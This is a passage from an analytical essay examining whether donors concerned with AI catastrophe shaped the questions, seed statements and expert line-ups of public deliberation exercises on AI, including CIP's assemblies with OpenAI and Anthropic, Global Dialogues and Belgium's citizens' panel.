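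The Survival and Flourishing Fund's first grant fits the dates better, but it was for general support, so CIP could spend it on anything. The fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) explains how it chose recipients. Six assessors each estimated how much good additional money would do at each applicant organisation. They then used software to take turns allocating the budget, discussed the results and revised their estimates. The two funders in that round, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, decided how much weight to give each assessor and could adjust the final amounts. The three assessors who agreed to be named, Olle Häggström, Steve Omohundro and Daniel Kokotajlo, have all written about catastrophic risk from AI.

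So people worried about catastrophe chose CIP, and presumably expected its work to help. The assessors judge whole organisations, and nothing in the announcement gives the fund a say over an assembly's questions. The procedure also favours applicants that at least one assessor is excited about, so a grant doesn't mean all six agreed. The two 2024 grants came through a separate body, the fund's Initiative Committee.

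In its public statement on conflicts of interest, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) says that it runs only on charitable donations and currently takes no money from commercial partnerships or contracts. This policy protects an assembly from a company that wants to buy a favourable result, but not from a charitable donor with strong opinions about the answer. The statement has no rule on whether donors may see or comment on questions before participants do. It also allows corporate philanthropy, such as the support from Google, which builds AI models. CIP's promise of "impartiality and methodological rigor" is welcome, but outsiders have no way to check it. A rule barring donors from reviewing seed statements or briefing materials would be a stronger safeguard.

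Participants may also have known less about the donors than readers of the report did. CIP says it told recruits that the process would inform decisions at leading AI labs and that the researchers wanted to build AI in line with the public's values. Its description of that message does not mention donors.

CIP is also connected to governments through people who have worked for both. Its staff founded two teams at the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, and left in 2024. The teams worked on societal impacts and on AI and democracy, so the connection is little evidence of a focus on extinction. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister until 2024, joined CIP in May of that year, after her ministry had been one of its partners. Her move ties organiser and commissioner more closely than any of the grants do, although no critic seems to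 have complained about it.

CIP has also published arguments that don't sound as if a safety-aligned funder dictated them. In its essay "The AI Safety Paradox", CIP argued that focusing only on making individual models safe could make the whole system more dangerous. The essay is only modest evidence that CIP is independent of its funders, since many people who fear catastrophe would agree with it.

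### Other recipients of Tallinn's money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported several other organisations that consult the public or build tools for doing so:

- The AI Objectives Institute, which makes software for summarising large numbers of public comments, has had about $1.8 million since 2021.
- The AI Policy Institute, a polling and advocacy group, had about $2.1 million in 2024 and 2025.
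- The AI & Democracy Foundation, which promotes deliberative methods for governing AI, had $195,000 in 2025 and at least $338,000 in 2026.
- The Meaning Alignment Institute, which collects people's values for use in training AI, has had about $450,000 since 2024.
- The Odyssean Institute, which advocates citizens' assemblies as part of planning for large-scale risks, had $79,000 in 2025.
- The Existential Risk Observatory, one of the two groups whose message testing Weiss-Blatt criticised, had $44,000 in 2022.

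Moskovitz also gave through the fund in 2026, but Tallinn alone funded that year's grants to the AI Objectives Institute, the AI & Democracy Foundation and the Meaning Alignment Institute. On this evidence, the "network" that critics describe is, at least for public engagement, mostly one man's giving. That concentration is a concern in itself, because several of these organisations would have to look for money at the same time if Tallinn lost interest.

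The fund also pays people who work on present harms. It gave $178,000 to AI Forensics, which investigates how platforms' algorithms behave, and $142,000 to the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. It also gave $75,000 to ACM FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, and $5,000 to Foxglove, a British group that takes technology companies to court. The four grants total $400,000, less than a fifth of what the AI Policy Institute received. Tallinn's money therefore also goes to people who don't share his fears, but these grants are too small to show that he gives both kinds of risk equal weight.

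### Exercises with other sponsors

Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data, convened the People's Panel on AI in 2023. The Omidyar Network funds both the group and CIP, but no safety-aligned donor to the group is known. The group's leaders, Tennison and Davies, write in *Let's give people power over AI* that decisions about AI "in our workplaces and communities" should include everyone. Britain also hosted a global summit on AI safety in 2023, where ministers concentrated on the most advanced models. Organisers choose the topic before the public has spoken, whether they start from workplaces and ask about managers, schools and councils, or start from the summit's agenda and ask about the laboratories.

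Companies' exercises tend to stay close to the product. Meta pays for Community Forums, deliberative surveys it runs with Stanford University. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes a deliberation on AI agents in which participants judged nineteen proposals, some on how an agent should remember a user's past behaviour. They preferred rules that let users make an active choice to a default setting. A company that sells assistants can use that answer soon, but it has less reason to ask whether it should be allowed to build the next assistant.

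CIP's exercise with OpenAI was similar in some ways, although OpenAI did not fund it. CIP wanted results that somebody could act on, so it designed the exercise around tests that developers could run on their models. Participants were mainly concerned about regulation and oversight, which such tests hardly address. The intended audience probably influenced the exercise's question more than any donor did.

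OpenAI has also funded public engagement itself. Its Democratic Inputs programme supported ten teams in 2023, including the one behind *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023), which piloted ways of connecting public discussions to AI governance. OpenAI is hard to classify. It would count as safety-aligned on a literal reading, because its leaders have warned of catastrophe and it once took a grant from Open Philanthropy, but it also sells the technology that participants are discussing. When examining an exercise OpenAI funded, its commercial interest is the more obvious influence to check first.

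The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked 3,610 registered voters to consider proposals that were mostly already before Congress, other regulators or the United Nations, such as testing software that decides on loans and benefits, and labelling deepfakes (Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence*). Experts on each side of the debate reviewed the text. Using existing proposals is a good way to limit a sponsor's control over the question, because legislators have already chosen the topics, but it leaves out anything they have ignored.

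The Maryland survey included a proposal for an international agency to oversee large AI projects, and its briefing on that proposal mentioned possible human extinction alongside experts who dismiss the fear. The survey's acknowledgements name the staff and the university but no outside funder, so readers can't confirm that no safety-aligned money was involved. If none was, a mention of extinction in a briefing can't by itself be a sign of such money. CIP's funding disclosure is better than the university's.

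The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) announced the results of a second survey, of 1,202 adults. They covered five domestic proposals and a ban on autonomous weapons, but not the agency for large AI projects.

Missions Publiques, a French organisation that runs citizen deliberations, announced a coalition with Stanford and Yale in February 2025. The coalition has more partners than a single project and will probably need several sponsors, so its funding will have to be traced separately for each exercise.

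| Project | Year | Funders | Partners | Safety-aligned link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIP's survey on AI risks | 2023 | Ford, Omidyar, OneProject, Amaranth, Survival and Flourishing Fund | OpenAI | One of several |
| CIP's wider assembly programme | From 2023 | Future of Life Institute, CIP's general donors | Anthropic, Taiwan's digital ministry, Creative Commons | One of several, with one grant for the programme itself |
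| CIP's Global Representation/Constitutions Project | 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund; any others unknown | RadicalxChange | Only funder identified |
| CIP's Global Dialogues, online consultations in many countries | From 2024 | CIP's general donors | Remesh, Prolific | One of several; past staff overlap with the UK AI Safety Institute |
| People's Panel on AI | 2023 | Omidyar, through its support for Connected by Data | Not established | None found |
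| Meta's Community Forums on AI | From 2023 | Meta | Stanford | None found |
| Democratic Inputs to AI | 2023 | OpenAI | Ten teams | Depends on how OpenAI is classified |
| Maryland's surveys | 2024, 2025 | Not named | Expert reviewers from each side | None found |
| Missions Publiques coalition | 2025 | Not established | Stanford, Yale | None found |

"None found" does not mean that a project had no safety-aligned money, because organisations don't always publish their donors and Coefficient Giving's public database is incomplete. The table contains no confirmed case of a safety-aligned funder paying for a whole exercise. CIP's constitutions project comes closest, but the record doesn't show who else contributed.

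### What a funding record can and cannot show

Grant records can help rule out some claims of donor influence. A donor who first paid in October did not buy influence over a question that participants had already answered in June, and a donor who supplies a twentieth of the budget is unlikely to dictate the agenda. The records can also show that a grant was restricted, for example to one named project, which gives the donor more say than general support would.

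These grants are poor evidence of influence over organisers, because donors choose organisations they already like. Suppose a foundation worried about runaway AI reads ten proposals for citizens' assemblies and funds the two that emphasise runaway AI. Neither organiser has changed a word to please the foundation, yet the public gets two assemblies on runaway AI and none on the other eight topics. Checking whether organisers changed their plans would miss this effect. To detect it, a researcher would need the rejected applications, which funders rarely publish.

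The cost of an exercise affects how much this matters. CIP estimates that an in-person deliberative poll costs $1–2 million and a global assembly more than $10 million. It says the pilot of its Global Dialogues, which had 1,200 participants in 68 countries, was ten to a hundred times cheaper. By those estimates, the Future of Life Institute's $150,000 would have bought around a tenth of an in-person poll but possibly an entire online one. Wealthy donors therefore have the most power over the expensive exercises, the ones that give participants time to question what they hear. More sponsors can afford the cheaper methods, but these involve less deliberation.

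The same reasoning applies to every funder in the table. A foundation devoted to racial or economic justice may pass over a good proposal on loss of control without thinking of itself as steering anybody. The best evidence on this is *AI and Democracy* (Shevin, Born and Kirby, 2026), a study commissioned by the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Shevin, Born and Kirby interviewed 40 funders, researchers and advocates in 2025, including people from Ford, Omidyar, CIP and what is now Coefficient Giving, and found funders clearly divided over which harms matter. Fewer than one in ten interviewees gave priority to runaway superintelligence. They acknowledge that their sample leaned heavily towards funders of nearer-term work, so the figure describes only that part of philanthropy.

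One interviewee thought the two camps disagree about the technology. Those who expect AI to be enormously powerful work on existential risk, while those who work on fairness "mostly think AI isn't very good". That is a caricature, but it would explain a lot. An assembly funded only by the fairness camp could brief members thoroughly on biased benefits software but leave them unprepared for systems much more capable than today's. Its sponsors would think they were sticking to the facts. Several interviewees saw common ground in "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could lose control bit by bit as institutions hand decisions to AI, without a sudden takeover. Both camps could fund an assembly on that subject and recognise their own concerns in it.

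The study discloses that two of its authors work for Packard, and that Shevin used to work for Ford and sits on the board of TechTonic Justice. Kevin de Liban of TechTonic Justice was among the interviewees. These ties don't discredit the interviews, but a safety-aligned funder's study with equivalent connections would attract immediate suspicion.

Mixed funding like CIP's seems to protect against steering by a sponsor, though one interviewee argued that funders who pool their money start to decide together and fall into groupthink. That danger is real when the donors share an outlook. It is smaller when one donor fears extinction and another cares mainly about inequality, because an organiser who tilts the questions to please the first risks losing the second donor's support.

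## Did the alignment assemblies put catastrophe in front of participants?

The assemblies did raise catastrophe, but as a small part of the agenda. In the June 2023 exercise with OpenAI, at most one in nine of the statements that CIP wrote for participants concerned advanced AI getting out of control. In the exercise with Anthropic the same year, three of the 21 seed statements touched on existential risk, and only one of these mentioned humanity. CIP's published findings for 2025 are mostly about trust, companionship and work.

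The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) warns in its *CIP Whitepaper* (2026) that letting profit-maximising markets direct reward-maximising AI could end in catastrophe. It also criticises "authoritarian technocracy", in which a few trusted companies or states control a dangerous technology and the public gives up its say for the sake of safety. An organiser with these opinions could easily have written them into a survey.

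### The June 2023 exercise with OpenAI

The 1,000 Americans who took part matched the population in age, gender, income and region. For two weeks they used All Our Ideas, a wiki survey tool, to vote on pairs of statements. Each statement completed the sentence "When it comes to making AI safe for the public ..."

The software then gave each statement a "priority score", which the Collective Intelligence Project describes as the ratio of its wins to its losses. The reported scores run from 20 to 67 and are most naturally read as percentages of contests won. A score of 67 would then mean that a statement won about two-thirds of its contests, not that 67% of Americans agree with it. A statement can score well because its rivals are weak, and a serious worry can score badly against more serious ones.

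After moderation, the pool held 136 statements, of which CIP had written 92 (68%) and participants 44 (32%). CIP planned its seed statements to cover the kinds of harm people might care about, the people affected, and who should measure and reduce the harm. It later sorted the pool into 15 categories, one of which, "Advanced AI", covers takeover and systems that develop survival instincts.

| Category, in order of average score | Statements | Share of the 136 |
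|---|---|---|
| Oversight | 5 | 4% |
| Understanding | 5 | 4% |
| Governance | 32 | 24% |
| Misuse | 19 | 14% |
| Performance and truthfulness | 12 | 9% |
| Advanced AI | 10 | 7% |
| Ecosystem (monopoly, arms races, open source) | 6 | 4% |
| Diversity and inclusion | 14 | 10% |
| Social and economic effects | 21 | 15% |
| Legality | 5 | 4% |
| Ethics and behaviour | 18 | 13% |
| Cognitive impact | 3 | 2% |
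| Wellbeing | 4 | 3% |
| Accessibility and who is affected | 9 | 7% |
| Non-interference (fear of heavy-handed rules) | 3 | 2% |

The counts add up to 166, so some statements must belong to more than one category, and the shares come to more than 100%.

These figures include both seeds and participants' own statements, so at most ten of the 92 seeds (11%) were about advanced AI. If CIP wrote the same proportion of that category as of the whole pool, the number is about seven. It could be lower still. CIP's report links to a spreadsheet of the seeds, and counting them would give the exact number.

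If the software showed all 136 statements equally often, about one pair in seven would have included a statement on advanced AI, so a participant who voted on twenty pairs would have seen about three such pairs.

Some statements in other categories might also count as catastrophic. CIP's definition of misuse runs from scams to biological weapons, and its "ecosystem" category includes arms races. Counting every statement in both categories would bring the total to at most 35, or 26% of the pool. That is certainly too many, because it includes statements about scams and monopolies, but even then about three-quarters of the pool would be about other things. Of the 24 risks that Saeri and colleagues put to their expert panel, at least two (dangerous capabilities and AI with conflicting goals), or 8%, would fit CIP's "Advanced AI" category. Comparing a list of risks with a list of survey statements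 gives only a rough standard, but by that standard CIP's 7% is unremarkable.

### How participants voted

"Advanced AI" came sixth of the 15 categories by average score. The top three categories, oversight, understanding and governance, all concern how to handle risks in general. Among the eleven categories that name a kind of risk, "Advanced AI" came third, behind misuse and performance but ahead of economic effects and of diversity and inclusion. So the participants gave takeover a fairly high priority.

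CIP then did very little with that result. Its six recommendations ask companies to:

- monitor the effects of their models after release
- test for overreliance
- show that they enforce their rules on acceptable use
- share data on how people use the models
- explain the technology better
- set up forums for public input

None of the six is specifically about loss of control. In explaining the first, CIP criticised Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published plan for handling dangerous capabilities. The policy covered national security threats and autonomous replication, and CIP wanted it to cover scams, disinformation and hate speech too. AI ethics critics make a similar criticism of safety-aligned organisations, but CIP itself had money from safety-aligned funders.

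The rankings are less precise than they look. A statement about models "used to spread misinformation" came 8th of 136, while one about models "used for disinformation" came 35th. Few members of the public would distinguish much between the two. If near-duplicates can finish 27 places apart, it matters little that "Advanced AI" came 6th rather than 4th or 8th.

Participants wrote all five of the highest-scoring statements. In the top one, which scored 67, a participant wrote that people should fully understand these systems and that overreliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern. In the other four, participants asked for sufficient regulation, controls on hate speech and violence, AI that helps people without hurting them, and no subversive uses. None of the five mentioned takeover or extinction. The Citizens Foundation, which runs All Our Ideas, concluded in *AI Risk Prioritization*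 (2023) that the public had expanded an expert agenda, not simply validated it.

That seems right. If authorship had made no difference to the ranking, participants' statements would have had about a 0.3% chance of taking all five top places. But their statements joined the pool later, so they probably went through fewer contests. Scores based on few contests vary more, so they tend to land near the top or bottom of a ranking. The last-place statement, which proposed getting rid of regulations and letting AI "run wild", also reads like a participant's work.

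The most alarming statement for which CIP quotes a score, "AI models are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons," scored 35 and came third from last. People may have rejected the danger or only the comparison to nuclear weapons, and a vote between two statements doesn't show which.

CIP chose the six participants for the roundtable with OpenAI from people who had expressed interest, after short calls with the first few to respond, so they are unlikely to be typical. One said that AI might become better than people at every decision, that governments would come to rely on it, and that people would "lose control over our life". CIP reported this under overreliance, though it could as easily have gone under loss of control. The comment is also very close to the "gradual disempowerment" on which some funders from both camps agree. A speaker in a transcript published by PDIS, a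 digital innovation unit of the Taiwanese government, said that the survey's 1,000 participants had helped to set the roundtable's agenda. CIP also used the meeting to get reactions to its own recommendations. In its written reply, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needs more thorough evaluation, and did not mention extinction either.

### The choices that did steer the exercise

CIP's design pushed participants in particular directions, though mostly not towards extinction. Three choices mattered most.

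The word "safe" in the prompt implied that AI needs to be made safe, which left little room for people who mainly wanted faster medical research or cheaper tutoring. This wording helps anyone who worries about harm, whether they fear biased hiring software or extinction. Inside the field, "AI safety" often means preventing catastrophe, but the participants clearly didn't read it that way, since their statements were about fact-checking and hate speech. People who fear overregulation have the best grounds for complaint. Only three of the 136 statements expressed that fear, and CIP's first finding was that people want regulation. A neutral prompt would probably have narrowed the result without reversing it, because the "run wild" statement scored 20, thirteen points below the next lowest.

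The pilot also focused on evaluations, the tests that developers run on their models. CIP wanted results that somebody could act on, and argued that separate tests can cover separate worries and that governments cannot make good policy without knowing how the models behave. Andresen (2023), in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, reported a discussion of the pilot at the OpenAI Forum with CIP's co-founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang. Siddarth said that organisers can't simply ask people what evaluations they would design, and Huang said that experts know what can plausibly be tested. Lama Ahmad, a policy researcher at OpenAI, called evaluations "actionable and important for AI companies".

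Evaluations suit OpenAI, because a test examines a model that the company has already decided to build. They also suit people worried about AI takeover better than people worried about monopoly. CIP could suggest tests for power-seeking and other existentially risky behaviour under "Advanced AI", but for the structure of the industry it had to fall back on economic studies, which no developer can run on a model. Critics of safety-aligned sponsors could make more of this imbalance than they have, though it did not keep social and economic effects out of the pool, which included 21 statements on them.

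The third choice was to remove statements that CIP "could not action on", such as "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL." The demand to scrap regulation stayed in the pool, although a company can't repeal regulations either. Participants could therefore vote against the most permissive position but not for the most restrictive one. The most obvious beneficiary was OpenAI, which develops AI. It also disadvantaged safety campaigners who want to halt development because they fear extinction. CIP's report does not give the number of statements removed for this reason, but it does include an example that critics could use against CIP.

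Participants could at least reject the subject of AI takeover by voting against every statement about it. They could also write their own statement calling it science fiction, though the moderators might have found that statement hard to act on too.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In the exercise with Anthropic, participants considered what rules a chatbot should follow. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a written list of principles. A model compares two answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how CIP and Anthropic replaced the company's list with one from the public. A sample of 1,002 Americans voted on statements one at a time on Polis, another wiki survey tool.

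The organisers supplied 21 seeds and labelled them by theme, trying for a fairly even spread. "Existential risk related" was one of the labels, so they intended the subject to appear. Three seeds carry it:

- "The AI shouldn't act in a way that might threaten humanity."
- "The AI shouldn't cause harm to the user or anyone else."
- "The AI should be obedient to the user."

Three of the 21 seeds is 14%, but most people would read the second of the three as a rule against everyday harm and the third as a rule about good service. That leaves one seed, or 5%, that is plainly about a threat to humanity. The organisers adapted it from Anthropic's existing constitution, and there is no sign that a donor asked for it. By comparison, six seeds concern equality, discrimination or the treatment of disadvantaged and non-Western groups.

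Huang and colleagues are too quick to conclude that the seeds probably made no material difference. They reason that 275 statements remained after moderation and that only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds. But participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before they could add their own, so the first people to write anything had read all 21 seeds. The organisers had supplied the seeds to show what a good statement looked like. Nine of the 21, including the one about humanity, appear almost word for word in the final constitution. Participants might still have written much the same things unprompted. The pilots without seeds can't settle this, because people in them were often confused and wrote off-topic statements.

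Participants themselves wrote about takeover. They proposed that AI should never control humans, should not have the ambition to rule or lead them, and "should not wish to eradicate humans". Some may have taken the idea from the seed, and others could have found it in newspapers, because the organisers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family.

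The researchers chose principles using a measure called group-aware consensus. The software grouped voters with similar opinions and found two groups. For each statement, the researchers estimated the probability that a random member of each group agrees, and multiplied the two probabilities. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the result is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

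This method keeps any statement that almost nobody opposes. Very few people want AI to threaten humanity, so the statement passes whether voters worry about it a lot or have never thought about it. The vote with OpenAI is better evidence of priorities, because there a statement on takeover had to beat one on misinformation or jobs.

Both constitutions appear in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), which makes a comparison possible.

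| Principles that concern | Public constitution (75 principles) | Anthropic's own (58 principles) |
|---|---|---|
| A threat to humanity, in so many words | 1 (1%) | 3 (5%) |
| Any of: a threat to humanity, ruling people, seeking power, putting the AI's interests first | 2 (3%) | 11 (19%) |

A looser count would raise the public's total to four by adding one principle on human autonomy and another on the AI not being jealous of humans. It would also raise Anthropic's total, since several more of its principles discourage a model from caring about its own identity. By either count, Anthropic's list has several times as many principles about dangerous AI as the public's.

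Part of the gap comes from editing. The researchers merged similar statements from the public but left the repetition in Anthropic's list, where the word "harmless" appears six times. Five public statements about AI threatening, eradicating, controlling or ruling people became two principles. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that keeping duplicates might have represented majority opinion better, and that the team was unsure it had made the right choice. The merging made AI takeover less prominent, which suggests the organisers were not trying to promote it.

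CIP alone moderated the statements, under criteria it had agreed with Anthropic. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and the moderators cut or merged about three-quarters of them. They rejected hateful, duplicate and nonsensical statements, along with anything that a list of principles could not achieve, such as a proposal to restrict access to AI for people with criminal records. They would presumably also have rejected a demand to stop building such systems, though the question "What rules should our AI follow?" was unlikely to prompt one. As in the exercise with OpenAI, the scope protected the developer. Huang and colleagues published the anonymised data, so critics can check whether the moderators favoured statements about catastrophe.

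The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the other on all nine dimensions they tested, such as disability and physical appearance, and did about equally well in language and mathematics. They also measured political slant and asked people to rate the models' helpfulness and harmlessness. They did not test for power-seeking or deception. The only clear benefit they could report from public involvement was lower social bias, which is a present harm.

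### Taiwan and Creative Commons

The other assemblies had narrower subjects. CIP lists the topics of its 2023 pilot with Taiwan's digital ministry as copyright, compensation, bias and discrimination, fair use, public services and wider effects on society. Only the last is broad enough to include a catastrophe. In March 2024 the ministry used CIP's methods to hold a national assembly on information integrity. In both cases CIP's partner was a government with its own problems to solve.

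Creative Commons' question about its licences also gave participants little opportunity to express a belief that AI would end the world. Topics are weaker evidence than a full count of statements, since an organiser can include a leading statement in an exercise on any subject. But sponsors have the most influence over the choice of topic, and the topics here were copyright, discrimination and false information.

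### Global Dialogues

A safety-aligned agenda is most likely to appear in Global Dialogues, the international survey by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), because CIP runs it continually and isn't tied to one company's product. In its launch statement, *Global Dialogues*, CIP said that a small group was deciding how and when to release models, what principles the models should follow and how to allow for different cultures and languages. CIP wanted to involve a wider range of people.

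The 2024 pilot had forty questions, including scenarios with trade-offs, and one result bears on catastrophic risk. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that more than 75% would give up significant benefits, including advances in health and financial support, to stop a single actor from dominating AI. Asking people to imagine that domination before they answer probably raises the number who object to it. The AI ethics critics also worry about concentration of power. One participant feared that a government in full control of AI would suppress individual freedom, which is a fear about how people would use AI rather than about AI escaping human control.

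The questions in 2025 moved closer to everyday life. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, seven rounds reached more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Its main findings were these:

- 67% use AI for emotional support at least once a month.
- 58% trust chatbots more than their elected representatives.
- 87.4% fear that children will become emotionally dependent on AI.
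- 55% think AI will make good jobs harder to find, and 28% think it will make them easier to find.

The published findings don't mention extinction or takeover. CIP's conclusions for governments concern chatbots that agree with users too readily and attachments that form without anyone intending them. In June 2023, CIP's own participants had given a statement about people becoming overly attached to chatbots as friends or romantic partners a score of 37, which put it among the bottom five. CIP was probably right to pursue the subject later, given how many people now use AI for company, but in doing so the organiser set the agenda, and it chose a present harm.

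The Collective Intelligence Project's headline findings show what it chose to write about, which may differ from what it asked. Its post *How the World Lives with AI* points readers to an open dataset, where anyone can count the questions. The post also shows how a write-up can make an answer sound stronger than it was. It says that one in three people believe their AI might be conscious, but the nearest figure in the index is 36.3%, for people who had felt that an AI "truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious". Someone could say yes because they felt understood, without believing the AI was conscious. One round did concentrate on whether people see AI as conscious, according to AI for Humanity's newsletter *Sigmund Droid*.

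The sixth round came closest to raising loss of control. It asked about AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, and how far people would trust them to act alone. *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), says that CIP developed the questions closely with an industry-wide forum whose members include Stanford, Meta, Microsoft and PayPal. A safety-aligned sponsor might have asked what happens when an agent resists being shut down. CIP names trade-offs between convenience, privacy, speed, efficacy and oversight, which are mostly the concerns of a company selling agents. CIP's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* argues that companies are already making these choices by default, so it is better to ask the public now. That is a reasonable defence of the timing, but it doesn't explain why companies should help write the questions.

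CIP also uses the answers to test AI systems. Agnew, its research director, describes a framework for finding which communities the models misrepresent when used as a substitute for human opinion, which is a question about fairness.

The index stops at the end of 2025, so the 2026 rounds need to be counted separately and compared with surveys that governments or universities ran that year.

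## What did participants read, and which experts did they hear?

Participants mostly heard about AI that was already in use. Britain's People's Panel on AI heard at least 22 named speakers in 2023, and none came from a safety-aligned organisation. Belgium's panel began in 2024 with demonstrations of fifteen existing applications. The 2025 Paris pilot was about work, the environment and healthcare. One member of the Effective Altruism Forum urged safety researchers to seek invitations to assemblies, but mainly out of fear that the organisers would leave out the danger.

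### How organisers choose experts and materials

The sponsor of a citizens' assembly usually hires a specialist firm to run it, and either the sponsor or the firm appoints an advisory board. The board's members are typically academics, officials and campaigners who disagree with one another. They read the draft briefing materials, point out errors and omissions, and suggest speakers. Some organisers also require balance, for example one opponent of a policy for every supporter. Once the sessions begin, assembly members can often ask for speakers who were not on the original list.

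Connected by Data organised the People's Panel, the Sortition Foundation recruited its members, the firm Hopkins Van Mil ran the discussions, and an independent evaluator observed. According to Connected by Data's *Involving the public in AI policymaking* (2024), the panel also had an advisory group. Before the sessions, Davies (2023) invited readers of *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* to volunteer as expert witnesses. An open invitation makes it harder for an organiser to exclude a viewpoint, although the people who respond will tend to be those who have spare time and a cause to promote.

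These safeguards have gaps. A sponsor who appoints the advisory board can choose people who share its priorities. The balance rule applies to policies and may not ensure a balance of topics. Two speakers who want to halt advanced AI and two who don't would satisfy it, even though all four would spend the day discussing runaway AI. Members can also request only people or arguments they have already heard of, so someone who has never come across the idea of losing control of AI won't ask for an expert on it, and someone who saw a documentary about it last month may ask for the main expert it featured.

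### What observers found in Belgium

Sixty residents met for three weekends on Belgium's panel, which was held while the country chaired the meetings of European Union ministers. Belgium's foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, says experts were always available to explain AI to them. Two political scientists, Petit and Oleart, also attended. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026), they argue that this panel and an earlier one on virtual worlds built support for policies that the institutions already favoured and that large technology companies had lobbied for. They use "citizenwashing" to mean an exercise that appears to involve the public when the public's input has no real prospect of changing anything. They examined how the organisers framed the subject, how that framing carried over into the sessions, and whether it reappeared in the recommendations.

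The panel's official report lends this some support. Missions Publiques, the French firm that ran both panels, records that members spent the first weekend learning from the fifteen demonstrations and identifying risks and opportunities. Petit and Oleart compare the presentations to a trade show. People who have just watched fifteen working products will probably think about how best to use them before they ask whether anyone should build them. The members recommended more investment in European AI and faster decisions about it, which is close to what European governments wanted to hear.

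But they also proposed measures that American technology companies would not have proposed. They wanted the EU to be able to force companies to withdraw misused systems and make training data available for inspection. They also suggested a European search engine and social network to keep personal data out of the United States and China.

The report also describes a fear of losing control to companies outside Europe, rather than to machines. Those companies build most AI products, so the members worried that Europe would lose control over which ones get built. They wanted global agreements on ethics (including the use of AI in armed conflict), on AI's effect on the climate and on social justice. The first of their nine key messages, listed in *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024), is about work.

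Petit and Oleart accept that citizens may agree with existing policy for good reasons. They worked as participant observers, so they can describe what the organisers did but can't show what the same sixty people would have concluded after a different first weekend. To measure the speakers' influence, organisers would have to split the members at random between two expert line-ups. With thirty people in each half, a difference of less than about 25 percentage points on a yes-or-no question could easily be due to chance. To detect a smaller difference, organisers would have to repeat the experiment in several assemblies, and few sponsors would pay for that.

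The Belgian case is mainly useful as a comparison for the accusation against safety-aligned sponsors. It is the best-observed case of organisers allegedly steering an AI assembly, but the alleged beneficiaries are a government and the technology industry.

### A forum post from February 2025

In February 2025, Missions Publiques and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab launched a coalition for public deliberation on AI. Democracy Without Borders reported that the coalition planned to involve 10,000 citizens from more than 100 countries. Soon after the launch, a call to action appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its author admitted that they had written it quickly and were not an expert on AI safety.

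The author worried that politicians would treat the first round of assemblies as the public's settled opinion. Suppose a world assembly on the climate had met in the early 1970s and concluded that air pollution was important but climate change could wait. Governments might have gone on quoting that conclusion long after the science had moved on. To prevent something similar with AI, the author made several suggestions:

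- Scientists should appear on television or popular YouTube channels, so that assembly members think of them when choosing extra speakers.
- Funders should reconsider how much they spend on explainers, documentaries and work with YouTubers in several languages, since some future members would see the results.
- Specialists in handling disagreement should offer to help the national projects.
- Well-informed people should consider becoming members themselves if an assembly takes volunteers, especially in countries where few people take the danger seriously.

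Critics could fairly use this as evidence of intent. The author wanted assemblies to discuss catastrophe more and had identified a part of the procedure that organisers don't fully control. The author reasoned that a government hostile to safety-minded speakers would find it harder to refuse one whom the assembly members had thought of themselves. The post also adds to Weiss-Blatt's collection of older forum posts, in which effective altruists advised one another to keep quiet about AI in public, because it shows that by 2025 at least one effective altruist was recommending the opposite.

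The suggestion about becoming a member is the most troubling, because a lottery is meant to produce people who arrive without a mission. The author thought, with some doubt, that having no professional connection to AI safety would make such a member more legitimate, but it would also make the member's mission hard to spot.

A good lottery makes this plan nearly useless. The Belgian organisers drew 16,200 addresses from a database covering three million residents, received 1,170 acceptances and chose 60 members. Ignoring quotas for age, region and so on, a person in the database who was determined to take part had about a 1 in 3,600 chance, so a thousand such people could have expected fewer than one seat between them. The People's Panel was easier to get into because the Sortition Foundation recruited from a list of people who had already opted in. About 490 of them applied for 12 places,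 so twenty campaigners among them could have expected about half a seat in total.

However, much of the post counts against the accusation. The author expected most assemblies outside the United States and Britain to dilute safety until it became invisible, which suggests the author did not believe that safety-aligned funders controlled the programmes. The post also included instructions that someone planning to rig an assembly would be unlikely to publish. The author told readers not to hijack the discussion, present one account of the danger as settled or hide conflicts of interest, and told funders to be open with film-makers about why they were paying.

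There is also no sign that any funder or researcher acted on the post. The one reader who commented asked where and when the assemblies would take place. The post shows that someone in the movement wanted to influence what assemblies hear, mostly by legitimate means, but not that a sponsor did.

Trying to become the expert people ask for is ordinary advocacy. Trade unions and AI companies can do it too, and the companies have much larger publicity budgets. The weakness of letting members request experts is that it favours people who are already famous. An organiser could reduce this bias by giving members a long list of possible experts, with each one's field, employer and funders, before inviting requests.

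### The Paris pilot

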